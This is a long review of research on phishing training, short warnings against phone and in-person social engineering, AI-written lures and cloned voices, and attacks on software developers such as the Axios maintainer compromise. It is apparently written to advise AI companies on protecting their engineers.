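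## The San Diego trial of phishing training, and the studies around it

An intruder can get in without exploiting a software flaw if an engineer types his password into a fake login page. Microsoft's push taught engineers to look for mistakes in software, which helps little in judging an email. The usual training for that is simulated phishing, which researchers have tested on thousands of people, far more than in any trial of threat modelling.

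One of the largest trials took place at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and staff in finance, human resources and IT. The hospital sent each of them a fake phishing email about once a month for eight months in 2023. The ten messages it used ranged in subject from a suspended account to a new dress code. Anyone who clicked on the link failed the test.

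The hospital had randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950, and they stayed in the same group throughout. In the control group, the link led to an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing. In the other four, it led to embedded training. Two groups got static lessons, which they only had to read, and two got interactive lessons with questions to answer. For each kind of lesson, one group got general advice and the other learned about the warning signs in the email they had just clicked on.

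### A difference of 1.7 percentage points

On average across the ten messages, 13.8 per cent of the control group and 12.0 per cent of the training groups clicked, an absolute difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. Ho and colleagues also report a 9.5 per cent relative reduction in the odds of failing, after adjusting for factors such as the message, the month and the person's earlier failures.

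In a trial this large, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one click. If the attacker emails 20 employees who decide independently, the probability that at least one clicks is about 95 per cent without the training and 92 per cent with it.

The hospital also required all staff to take a yearly online security course that heavily emphasized social engineering. People who had completed it in the past month failed the phishing tests about as often as people who were overdue to repeat it. This comparison would miss a permanent benefit, because almost everyone had taken the course at some point. But a permanent benefit seems unlikely, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, what people learned from such training faded within one to five months.

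The choice of message mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a warning about their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on an update to the vacation policy. With the vacation message, none of the four lessons made much difference. Dameff and Mirian, who worked on the trial, summed this up in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (2025) as "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate". A security department could therefore report steady progress by making each month's messages easier to recognise as phishing.

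In the first month, about 10 per cent of employees clicked. By the eighth, 56 per cent had clicked at least once. Hundreds avoided seven messages and then fell for the last one, so passing a few tests didn't mean somebody was safe.

### Who finishes a lesson

Most employees barely looked at the lessons. They closed between 37 and 51 per cent of them immediately, depending on the type of lesson, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. They finished only 24 per cent. People were no more likely to finish the first lesson they saw than later ones, so boredom with repeated tests doesn't seem to be the reason. The hospital also taught only those who had clicked, typically about a tenth of those who received a given message.

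In the most encouraging result, people who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than people who received one and didn't finish it. The hospital assigned the lessons at random, but employees chose whether to finish them. Those who finished may have been people who would have clicked on fewer phishing links anyway, because they were more careful or had quieter jobs.

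Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a static lesson did no better than those who closed it. But employees could finish a static lesson by scrolling to the bottom and pressing a button, whereas an interactive lesson required them to answer every question. Finishing an interactive lesson may therefore have been a better sign that someone was already careful.

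Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, because employees were assigned to them at random. The groups with interactive lessons had an average failure rate of 12.0 per cent, and those with static lessons 12.1 per cent. Finishing an interactive lesson could still help, since so few people finished that even a real 19 per cent benefit would have lowered the group's average by at most about half a percentage point. The hospital could have tested this by giving randomly chosen employees time off from other work to complete the lesson.

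Each additional static lesson that a person finished was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing. Again, this may reflect the people rather than the lessons, because only those who kept clicking could finish several.

### A training page that made people feel safe

Embedded training seems to have backfired at a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports a study in which 14,733 employees received eight fake messages over 15 months. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as entering a password or allowing a program hidden in a document to run.

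Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page after a dangerous action. They went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, 27 per cent more than the 2,155 in the untrained half. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page was a defence that had stopped a real attack. This explanation is tentative, because only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

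Warnings worked much better. The company randomly gave one third of the employees a short warning above each fake message, one third a longer warning with reasons, and one third no warning. Employees who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 among those who saw the short warning and 893 among those who saw the long one. The difference between the two warnings wasn't statistically significant. Like the reminders that helped developers find security flaws, the warnings appeared while people were making the decision.

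A real warning system would probably work less well. The company put these warnings on every fake message that the two groups received, but a real filter misses some attacks. It also flags some legitimate messages, which may teach people to ignore the warnings.

The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10 per cent of the reports on fake messages arrived within five minutes and at least 30 per cent within half an hour. In the last five months, employees reported enough real phishing to reveal 252 large campaigns. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department had to examine only one or two a day.

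Reporting is easier to rely on than perfect vigilance, because one recipient who suspects a message and reports it can protect everyone who hasn't yet opened it. But reporting doesn't help an engineer who is the only recipient.

### The reminder and the lesson

Some of the same researchers then tested which part of embedded training has an effect. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake messages in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some people who entered their login details saw a lesson immediately. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed.

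In the control group, ten of the 127 people who fell for at least one message fell for all three. One of 151 did in the lesson group, and two of 136 did in the warning email group. The numbers are small, but both of these groups did significantly better than the control group overall. Since the warning email didn't explain how to recognise phishing, Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the lesson. They didn't test a reminder without the threat of compulsory training and the copy to the manager, so those may have helped too.

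The researchers also interviewed 20 employees who had failed at least two of the tests. Almost none had read the training page, and the few who had read it said they already knew what was on it. One employee said he clicked all three links because "ah, mail? Ah, link? That's just my way of working".

Giving the lesson the next day worked as well as giving it immediately, which suggests that a company needn't interrupt busy people. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting phishing made no measurable difference.

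The lesson significantly reduced the number of people who repeatedly gave away their passwords, but not the number who repeatedly clicked. The San Diego trial counted only clicks, so it could have missed people who learned to look at a website before typing anything into it.

### Why the studies disagree

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training that employees took before any fake message arrived. At an American financial technology firm, about 12,000 people took a compulsory course, either lectures alone or lectures with exercises, and 462 took none. Within three months, each person received one fake message. Of the trained employees, 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of the untrained.

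The title claims more than this result supports, because the untrained group was small. By a rough calculation, the figures are consistent with anything from a two-point drop in clicks to a rise of about 3.5 points. Training could have helped as much as it did in San Diego without the study detecting it.

Training may also have helped with the hardest messages. Rozema and Davis describe this result as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is still weak, because at most about 170 untrained people received a hard message.

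The studies may disagree partly because the delay between messages differed. The table lists the four trials that had randomly chosen control groups, ordered by that delay.

| Workplace | Delay | Trained staff | Untrained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss company, 2021 | At least two weeks between messages | 1 of 151 people who fell for a message fell for all three | 10 of 127 |
| San Diego hospital, 2023 | About a month between messages | 12.0% clicked on an average message | 13.8% |
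| Large company, 2019–20 | About two months between messages, on average | 2,730 dangerous actions | 2,155 |
| Financial technology firm, 2024–25 | Up to three months after the course | 10.5% clicked | 9.8% |

The results look worse as the delay grows. This fits Lain and colleagues' suggestion that a test makes people more alert for a few weeks before the effect wears off. But the trials also used different lessons, messages and measures of failure, so delay may not be the main reason.

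Most earlier studies found that training helped, according to the review by Ho and colleagues. Many took place in laboratories, where volunteers had time to learn. In one of them, participants spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas half of the sessions in San Diego lasted less than ten seconds. Good teaching could easily work in the laboratory and still fail in San Diego. An AI company that set aside time for training would be like the laboratory in that respect, but its engineers would still face the attacks later, while busy with something else.

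Some studies in real workplaces were also positive. Hillman and colleagues, and Kumaraguru and colleagues, found that employees failed fewer phishing tests over time, but neither study had an untrained group for comparison, so the later messages may just have been easier. Siadati and colleagues studied a company with 19,000 employees, using a statistical model to allow for differences between messages, and concluded that people got better at spotting the persuasive ones.

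The most optimistic recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees in 20 companies of a European group through 2024. Each employee was sent up to ten fake messages, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short lesson before resuming normal work. The paper reports that the rate of successful attacks halved within six months.

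Compulsory lessons and frequent tests could well have caused some of this improvement. But there was no untrained group for comparison, and the success rate of individual messages ranged from zero to 36 per cent, so changing which messages were sent could have had a large effect. The employer also makes staff take holidays in July and August, which leaves fewer people to click about six months after the first test. In the 2024 Swiss study, compulsory training did not significantly help people who had failed twice, but that comparison included only about 60 people.

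The content of the lesson may still matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at an American university. Employees who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the lesson still seemed to make another click slightly more likely. This effect largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotions or explained clearly how to report an attack, and was slightly stronger when the lesson pointed out the clues in the email.

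These are statistical estimates, and the pages were not assigned at random, so they need to be tested in a randomized trial. If they are right, a lesson should focus on telling people what to do next. In Chen's experiment with employees, trained staff reported more of the test messages, which also suggests that reporting is easier to teach than never clicking.

### One fake among thousands of messages

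Practice works best when people attempt similar tasks many times and soon find out whether they were right, as developers do when they test their code. An employee who falls for a real phishing message usually notices nothing wrong and may never learn what happened.

Suppose an engineer receives 100 messages each working day, and one of the 2,000 he gets in a month is a phishing test. Examining every message for an extra ten seconds to catch that one would take him about five and a half hours, so it's hardly surprising that people go back to opening messages quickly. The next attack will probably also look different, so what he learned from a fake password warning may not help him spot a message about a fake dress code.

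Being busy makes this worse. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues in which multitasking and a heavy load on working memory severely impaired people's ability to detect phishing. Training can teach people the signs of an attack, but it can't give them more attention when they are busy with a product launch.

This part of the San Diego trial probably applies best to engineers, who are also busy and care about their holidays. They know more than most hospital staff about web addresses and malicious files, but that knowledge only helps if they stop to use it. The interviews in Switzerland suggest that even people who knew the signs of phishing often didn't stop to use what they knew.

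The trial is weaker evidence of how often engineers would click. Ho and colleagues didn't report results for the hospital's IT staff separately, and Lain and colleagues say it's unclear whether their 2022 findings apply to software companies. The hospital's messages were standard templates, whereas a government that wanted model weights could write to one engineer about his own project. The most successful message in the European companies that Tóth and colleagues studied imitated a notification from Jira, which many software teams use to track their work.

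An AI company could also teach in ways that the hospital didn't try. Ho and colleagues accept that live instructors who explain each person's mistakes might do much better, but doubt that large organisations could afford them. A firm that can spare its engineers for two weeks could afford such instructors more easily than a hospital with almost 20,000 employees.

### Messages written by AI

Attackers once had to choose between sending a crude message to many people and spending time on a good message to a few. They can now use AI systems to write a different message for each person with little effort.

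*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university. In that study, AI-written phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails written by communications professionals. This is a demanding comparison, since few criminals write as well as communications professionals.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested messages that an AI system wrote based on people's social media posts. One group of participants rated these messages, and another rated ordinary phishing emails from an existing collection. The AI-written messages scored higher for realism (4.17 versus 3.77) and seemed less suspicious. Among the AI-written messages, the more personal ones aroused less suspicion, so some of the advantage may come from the personal details rather than the quality of the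 writing. Because participants were rating emails for researchers, the scores don't show how many people would click at work.

In San Diego, the share of people who fell for a phishing message differed by almost 30 percentage points between the weakest and strongest messages, while training reduced it by less than two. AI systems would make the problem worse just by helping ordinary attackers write messages as convincing as the one about the vacation policy. Advice to look for spelling mistakes will also become less useful. Rozema and Davis raise the same concern about the Phish Scale, a US government method for rating how hard a phishing message is to detect, because it partly depends on counting visible errors.

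### A login that a fake website can't steal

Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations would probably get more protection by spending their money on technical defences. They recommend multi-factor authentication with a physical device, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

The type of device matters. UC San Diego's announcement of the results, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, recommends two-factor authentication in general, but many forms of it require the user to type in a six-digit code from a phone. A fake website can collect that code and pass it to the real website before it expires.

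A security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, prevents this. When an engineer registers the key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers for that website's address. The website stores one, and the other never leaves the key. At each login, the website sends a new random number, and the browser gives the key the address the engineer is visiting. The key uses its secret number to produce a signature, a reply that the website can check but only the key can produce.

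Suppose the engineer follows a phishing link to a website whose address differs from the real one by a single letter. Even if he is fooled, the browser gives the key the fake address, and the key has no secret number for that address. If the attacker forwards a random number from the real website, he still can't get a signature that the real website will accept. Passkeys built into phones and laptops can do the same job.

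This is the deeper kind of security that Yudkowsky described with his example of the password file, because the company no longer has to assume that every engineer will notice the wrong letter. A password manager gives some of the same protection by not filling in the password on a fake site, but a determined user can still copy it by hand.

The protection disappears if the company also lets people who have lost their key log in with a password and a code. An attacker would ask for those instead, or phone the help desk and pretend to be an engineer who needs a new key. Keys can also be inconvenient, and a company has to replace lost ones without making it easy for impostors to get them.

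A security key also doesn't stop an engineer from opening a malicious file. A program in that file could copy the engineer's login token, which would let the attacker in without the key. Some of the messages in the San Diego trial imitated attacks that install software, so security keys would have stopped only some of the attacks the hospital simulated.

The key would make it harder for a stranger to take over a colleague's account and send the engineer the late-night request for a training log. It wouldn't stop the engineer from replying with the log if the stranger convinced him another way.

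## Short warnings against deception by telephone and in person

A stranger who can't get past a security key can still phone the engineer or walk into the office. Researchers have tested these attacks on far fewer people than they have phishing. Still, in two experiments at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, a short warning helped much more than the lessons in San Diego did, but in one experiment the benefit was gone after two weeks.

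### A stranger asks for the key

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to visit 118 employees in their offices and, following a script, ask for their office keys. Some of the employees had already received a leaflet about social engineering and a small reminder of its message. Of these, 37.0 per cent gave a stranger their key, compared with 62.5 per cent of the employees who had received no warning.

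These percentages fit 45 of 72 people and 17 of 46, so by a rough calculation the warning could have reduced compliance by 8 to 43 percentage points. *Experimental social engineering*, Bullee's 2017 doctoral thesis, gives results for 162 people. The larger sample lowers the compliance rate without a warning slightly, to 58.6 per cent, and leaves the rate with a warning unchanged. The extra people all seem to have been in the unwarned group, so the thesis still had only 46 warned employees.

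The warning wouldn't have kept a persistent thief out. If employees decide independently, a thief who asks three warned people would get at least one key about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if they hadn't been warned.

### A call about spam

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) tested how long a warning stays effective. Four students in their early twenties phoned 48 university researchers on a Monday. Each caller said that the researcher's computer was sending spam, that three other people had needed the same help that morning, and that fixing it would take two or three minutes. The caller then asked the researcher to visit a website, enter an employee number, and download and run a program.

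Some research groups, chosen at random, had received a warning one week before the calls, and others two weeks before. An emailed leaflet explained how scammers work, how to detect them and what to do. Staff also got a card holder with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." A leaflet takes a few minutes to read, much less time than even the one-hour class in New York.

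| Experiment | Complied without a warning | Complied after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Office keys, 118 people | 62.5% | 37.0% |
| Office keys, 162 people | 58.6% | 37.0% |
| Telephone, one week after the warning | 12 of 26 (46%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Telephone, two weeks after the warning | 12 of 26 (46%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Telephone, larger sample in the thesis (92 people) | 40% | 17% |

The fall from 46 to 9 per cent is large, but it depends on 11 people. If one more of them had run the program, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The comparison also wasn't strictly random, because the researchers counted people as warned only if they remembered receiving the material, and put everyone else in the control group. The warned groups may therefore have contained the more attentive people, which would exaggerate the benefit.

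That can't explain the result after two weeks, though. Those 11 people also remembered the warning, and six of them ran the program anyway.

Hardly anyone expects to fall for such a request. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's own account of his research, describes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands in which none said they would install software for an unknown caller and 3 per cent said they would give a stranger their office key. In the experiments, 40 per cent installed the software and 59 per cent handed over their key.

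The calls went to doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors below the top rank, whose work resembles AI research more than nursing does. But the callers were students reading from a script, and a professional who had studied one particular engineer would probably succeed more often. University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) reports that merely greeting staff by name in a phishing email raised the response from 19.3 to 28.9 per cent.

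### How often to repeat a warning

If the telephone results are taken at face value, a company should repeat its warning every week. Compliance was 37 percentage points lower than in the control group after one week, but 8 points higher after two. If the effect fell in a straight line between those dates, half of the one-week benefit would be gone by about day 10 and all of it by about day 13. Engineers warned every four weeks would then be unprotected more than half the time.

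At five minutes a week, the warnings would take each engineer a little over four hours a year. For a company with 1,000 engineers, that is about two person-years.

But this schedule rests on two groups of 11 people. If one person in 11 complied, the true compliance rate could be as high as about 41 per cent, and if six did, it could be anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent, so the real decline could be much slower. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time* (Derksen, 2022), a student project at Twente, combined many experiments. The benefit of training also fell with time, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

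Weekly warnings might also stop working because people get used to them. CREST cautions that repeating the same message is ineffective and could be counterproductive, and recommends regular training with fresh material. It also recommends training people when they join, because young employees with only a few years' service were the most vulnerable to phishing. Going by the telephone figures, the protection from that training would wear off within a recruit's first month.

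A company could instead send a warning the day someone reports a suspicious call. An attacker who has failed with one engineer may well try another that week, so the warning would arrive when it was most useful. News of a real attack on their own company should also hold engineers' attention better than a leaflet.

### Why a recent, specific warning might work

Engineers learn from general awareness training that people may try to deceive them, but they still have to recognise during a conversation that a friendly caller is doing so. A specific warning can spare them that judgment, as the rule about run data does. For example, they can be told to hang up and ring the help desk whenever a caller asks them to install something.

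Bullée and colleagues suggest that their material may have been too abstract. Two weeks later, people could remember the leaflet when a researcher asked about it, but the call may not have brought it to mind. The card holder doesn't seem to have helped much by then. The website asked for an employee number, and the caller told people to look on the back of their employee card. Anyone who kept the card in the holder would have had the words "Verify all requests" in front of them. The researchers don't report how many people used the holder.

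A telephone call also leaves people less time to remember a warning. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson point out that a live conversation makes people feel they must respond quickly, whereas an email can wait. The caller in the Twente experiment also appeared to be doing the researcher a favour, which tends to make people feel they owe something in return, an effect psychologists call reciprocity. But every caller used the same script, so the experiment can't show how many people would have complied with a caller who was in no hurry or offered no help.

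The office-key experiment isolated the effect of one technique, authority. Half of the visitors used it to persuade the employee, and it made no significant difference. This is surprising, because Bullée (2018), in *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks*, found that authority was by far the most common technique in 74 attacks described in books by social engineers. But those books only show which techniques the attackers chose, and some of the attacks might have worked without authority. Workman (2008), in *A test of interventions for security threats from social engineering*, found that obedience to authority strongly predicted an attack's success, as did trust, commitment and how people assessed the threat. The best treatment depended on which of these was most prominent.

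An engineer can end a phone call and ring back on a number from the staff directory. This removes the time pressure and works against all of the techniques, so it doesn't depend on the engineer working out which one the caller is using, which can't be expected of them.

None of the people at Twente practised doing this. Rehearsal might make the response last longer, although practised skills fade too. In one study that Bullée and colleagues cite, medical students were significantly worse at resuscitation ten weeks after training. A game is one way to practise. In *Weaponize personnel against social engineering attacks via gamified active inoculation*, Kok (2021) borrowed from vaccines the idea of exposing players to small doses of persuasion so that they build up resistance to it.

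### Shoppers who disclosed anyway

Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) got a more discouraging result, reported in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*. They asked visitors to a Dutch shopping district for their email address and nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number. They also asked online shoppers what they had bought and where. The researchers tested two precautions. One was priming people with questions that would bring the danger of online attacks to mind, and the other was a warning against disclosing personal information.

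Neither reduced disclosure. Overall, 79.1 per cent of the visitors gave their email address and 43.5 per cent gave the bank account digits. There were even signs that the warning made people disclose more.

The priming result is fairly easy to reconcile with the Twente experiments, because people who are only asked about a danger aren't told what to do about it. The warning's failure is harder to explain, since the warning was specific and the shoppers had presumably received it only minutes earlier. They may have seen little harm in answering a survey, and someone who warns you to be careful with your data can seem more trustworthy. If so, a warning may do less to stop an engineer from answering a stranger's questions about his work than to stop him from running a stranger's program.

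### What the wider evidence adds

*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullee and Junger, 2020) combined 37 results from 19 experiments with 23,146 participants. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. Training worked better when it was intensive and when its focus was narrow. The Twente leaflet was narrow but not very intensive, so the size of its effect after one week is a little suspicious.

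Derksen puts the average effect at about 0.5 standard deviations, so a typical trained person did better than about 69 per cent of untrained people. Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* describes a later analysis of 69 studies of cybersecurity training in general. The average effect was 0.75, but most of those studies measured things like knowledge and intentions. Where researchers compared the behaviour of separate groups, the effect was only 0.36 and wasn't statistically significant.

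The studies are also often weak. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers. Most report that training helped, but most didn't use an experimental design, and samples were often small.

### Calls in a colleague's voice

The Twente callers had unfamiliar voices, but an attacker can now use AI to clone a colleague's voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

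Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested 1,768 people with an online game. Players heard a recording, decided whether it was real or fake, and immediately learned the answer. They recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as in a similar study in 2021. But they correctly accepted only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, down from 72.7 per cent. Fakes from commercial systems were the hardest to recognise, at 61.3 per cent. (Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, one of the companies that sell such systems.)

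If one in every 1,000 calls from colleagues were fake, an engineer who judged them by ear at these overall rates would suspect about 360 of the real calls and have a 29 per cent chance of missing the fake one. He would probably be less suspicious than the players, who knew that about half of the recordings were fake, but he would then miss more fakes.

Practice helped the players a little. Accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent among people who had played more than 15, and it stopped improving after about 20. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. The researchers didn't test whether the gain lasted.

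Technical knowledge doesn't help much either. Players who rated themselves as IT experts scored about four percentage points higher than everyone else. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that a computing education made no difference, though one study found that training sessions could help.

Most of these experiments used ordinary speech, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls, read either by people or by generic AI voices. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, and often felt fairly confident. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. The study is too small to show that people generally do worse than guessing, but it gives trainers little reason to teach engineers to listen for cues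 like filler words.

Ringing back still works against a cloned voice, unless the attacker also controls the colleague's phone. People need to ring back even when a call sounds completely normal, and after video calls too. Müller and Choong cite a case in which a finance worker paid $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Nobody appears to have repeated the Twente telephone experiment with a colleague's cloned voice, so we don't know whether a leaflet would make people ring back someone whose voice they recognise.

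### AI systems that persuade better than experts

AI systems can also supply the arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy in typed conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to an AI system and 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

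In these experiments, the researchers trained the debaters but not the people they were trying to persuade. They let the debaters study the AI system that had beaten them, which didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive. There seems to be no published trial of training people to resist an AI system this persuasive. The closest evidence the researchers cite is that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive.

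Teaching engineers to judge a stranger's arguments more carefully also looks unpromising. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with whether participants thought their partner had made things up (0.05).

Changing someone's opinion on a policy is easier than getting an engineer to break a rule when doing so could get him fired, so these results don't show how many engineers would send a training log. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but an attacker only needs the engineer to stay persuaded long enough to send a file.

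The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

An engineer who ends the conversation to check with a colleague stops that flow of information. The advantage might also be smaller by telephone, since an AI caller can't usefully talk much faster than a person, but the experiments covered only typed conversations. However, AI callers could phone every engineer in a company at once, before the first report of a suspicious call led to a warning.

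## Social engineering aimed at software developers

The available figures on technical staff don't support the idea that software engineers are harder to fool than the hospital staff in the San Diego trial. An AI company might expect them to be, because engineers know how a login works, which most of the hospital staff didn't need to know for their jobs, and spend much of their time finding out why things fail. But attackers have deceived some very experienced developers, often through habits that make those developers good at their jobs.

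### Click rates in technical departments

The security company F-Secure sent each of 82,402 people in four organisations one of four fake phishing emails. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) gives separate figures for technical departments in two of the organisations. These two organisations were in finance and retail, according to ITPro's *IT staff fail phishing tests more often than non-technical workers*. One of the technical departments was DevOps, whose staff build and run the systems that test and deploy software.

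| Share who clicked | Finance | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| DevOps | 26% | 30% |
| IT | 24% | 21% |
| Whole organisation | 25% | 11% |

Technical staff weren't especially good at reporting the emails either. In one organisation, IT ranked third and DevOps sixth out of nine departments. In the other, DevOps ranked twelfth and IT fifteenth out of sixteen.

Connor doesn't say how many people worked in each department, so the retailer's high DevOps figure might come from a small group. That group might also have received a more persuasive email than its colleagues. F-Secure counted clicks, but a developer who isn't fooled may still click on a suspicious link to see where it leads. This is a bad habit on a computer that holds a company's logins.

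Among the people who clicked, those in IT and DevOps were more likely to tell F-Secure that they had noticed phishing emails in the past. They may receive more of these emails or overrate their ability to spot them. Someone can know a lot about computers without ever having practised spotting deception, so Connor goes too far in doubting that training can help other staff if even technical people do no better.

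F-Secure ran the study and had a commercial interest in one of its recommendations, a button for reporting suspicious emails. BetaNews' *Employees are pretty good at spotting phishing emails* describes the company's own plugin for this. The button did seem to help. In an organisation that gave it to only some groups, those groups reported 44 per cent of the emails, while everyone else reported 11 per cent. But in the first five minutes after an email arrived, more than three times as many people fell for it as reported it.

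NCC Group, another security firm, analysed more than 360,000 simulated phishing emails sent to its customers' staff. IT services was among the three sectors with the highest click rates. Those figures cover all staff at IT services companies, so they are weaker evidence about engineers than F-Secure's.

### A coding test from a recruiter

A targeted attack can take more advantage of the victim's profession than a mass email can. In a campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview and attribute to North Korea, attackers pose as recruiters, offer software developers a job interview, and ask them to complete a coding test that contains malicious code.

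Developers routinely run code that other people wrote, and employers often set coding tests. A candidate who wants to make a good impression may be reluctant to ask why the project needs to run on his own computer. He also can't easily consult colleagues, because he may not want them to know he is looking for another job.

Suspicion would help the candidate most before he runs the project, but he doesn't have to decide whether the recruiter is genuine. He can run every such test in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that he can delete, with none of his passwords or work files on it. Cisco Talos, a group of security researchers, found that malware linked to these interviews checks whether it is running in a virtual machine. A project that seems safe there might therefore behave differently on his real computer, so he shouldn't move it over.

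Engineers at AI companies are in demand, so an approach from a recruiter wouldn't surprise them. A company could give every engineer a disposable virtual machine for running unfamiliar code, without asking what they use it for. Telling staff that the machine is for job interviews would be awkward, but they would probably realize they could use it for them.

### A video call that needed an update

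Jason Saayman was the lead maintainer of Axios, an open-source package that many JavaScript programs use. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project's code. In March 2026, attackers took over Saayman's computer and released two malicious versions of Axios. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, according to The Hacker News (2026). SecurityWeek compares the group's methods with those used in the fake job interviews.

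Solar Designer (2026) copied much of Saayman's account to a security mailing list. Someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman and invited him to a Slack workspace. It had the company's branding, channels with plausible posts, and profiles that seemed to belong to its staff and to other open-source maintainers. Saayman then joined a Microsoft Teams meeting with what looked like a group of people. He saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, and he installed the missing item because he assumed it had to do with Teams. The program he installed gave the attackers remote access to his computer, including the login they needed to publish Axios.

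Many people rush through installing meeting software, which is the habit behind that last step. Willison (2026) says in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* that he often has to install it at the last moment, and accepts whatever it asks for so that he won't be late. He is a software developer who writes about security, so he presumably knows the danger.

The request to install something was a better point for Saayman to stop than the founder's first message, when the fake company was convincing and nobody had asked him for anything dangerous. He could have left the meeting and looked for the update on Microsoft's website, or asked to talk by phone. Jean Burellier, another maintainer the attackers approached, declined the supposed update and asked to reschedule, according to The Hacker News, and they stopped pursuing him. Refusing to install anything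 during a call works even for someone who still half believes the call is real.

Hackread's *UNC1069 Targets Node.js Maintainers via Fake LinkedIn, Slack Profiles* reports that the attackers spent weeks building a relationship before sending a suspicious link. In the Twente telephone experiment, a warning no longer helped after two weeks. If engineers forget warnings that quickly, an attacker can keep chatting until they do. A company might do better to have engineers' computers show a prompt about where a new program came from, since that reminder would appear when they were about to install it.

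### How the attack reached OpenAI

The first malicious version of Axios was available for just under three hours, from 00:21 to 03:15 UTC on 31 March. In that time, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. The process had access to a certificate that shows Mac users that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made a malicious program look like ChatGPT.

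OpenAI says in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the process ran its steps. It replaced the certificate anyway. It blamed a faulty configuration that made the process follow a label that can move to newer code, instead of naming one exact version, and accept new packages immediately.

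A one-day waiting period would have prevented this download, because the malicious version was gone by then. Such a rule depends on someone else examining the package in the meantime. Outsiders detected the Axios attack within about 40 minutes. When users reported it on the project's page, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. A collaborator noticed the deletions, warned the other users and contacted npm, the service that distributes the package.

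OpenAI had started introducing a waiting period when another attack reached it in May through a package called TanStack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), two employees' computers didn't yet have the new settings and downloaded malware. The attackers stole a limited number of credentials, such as passwords or access keys, from code repositories the two employees could access. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had taken its intellectual property or misused the credentials. OpenAI doesn't explain how they got into TanStack, so the attack may not have involved deceiving anyone.

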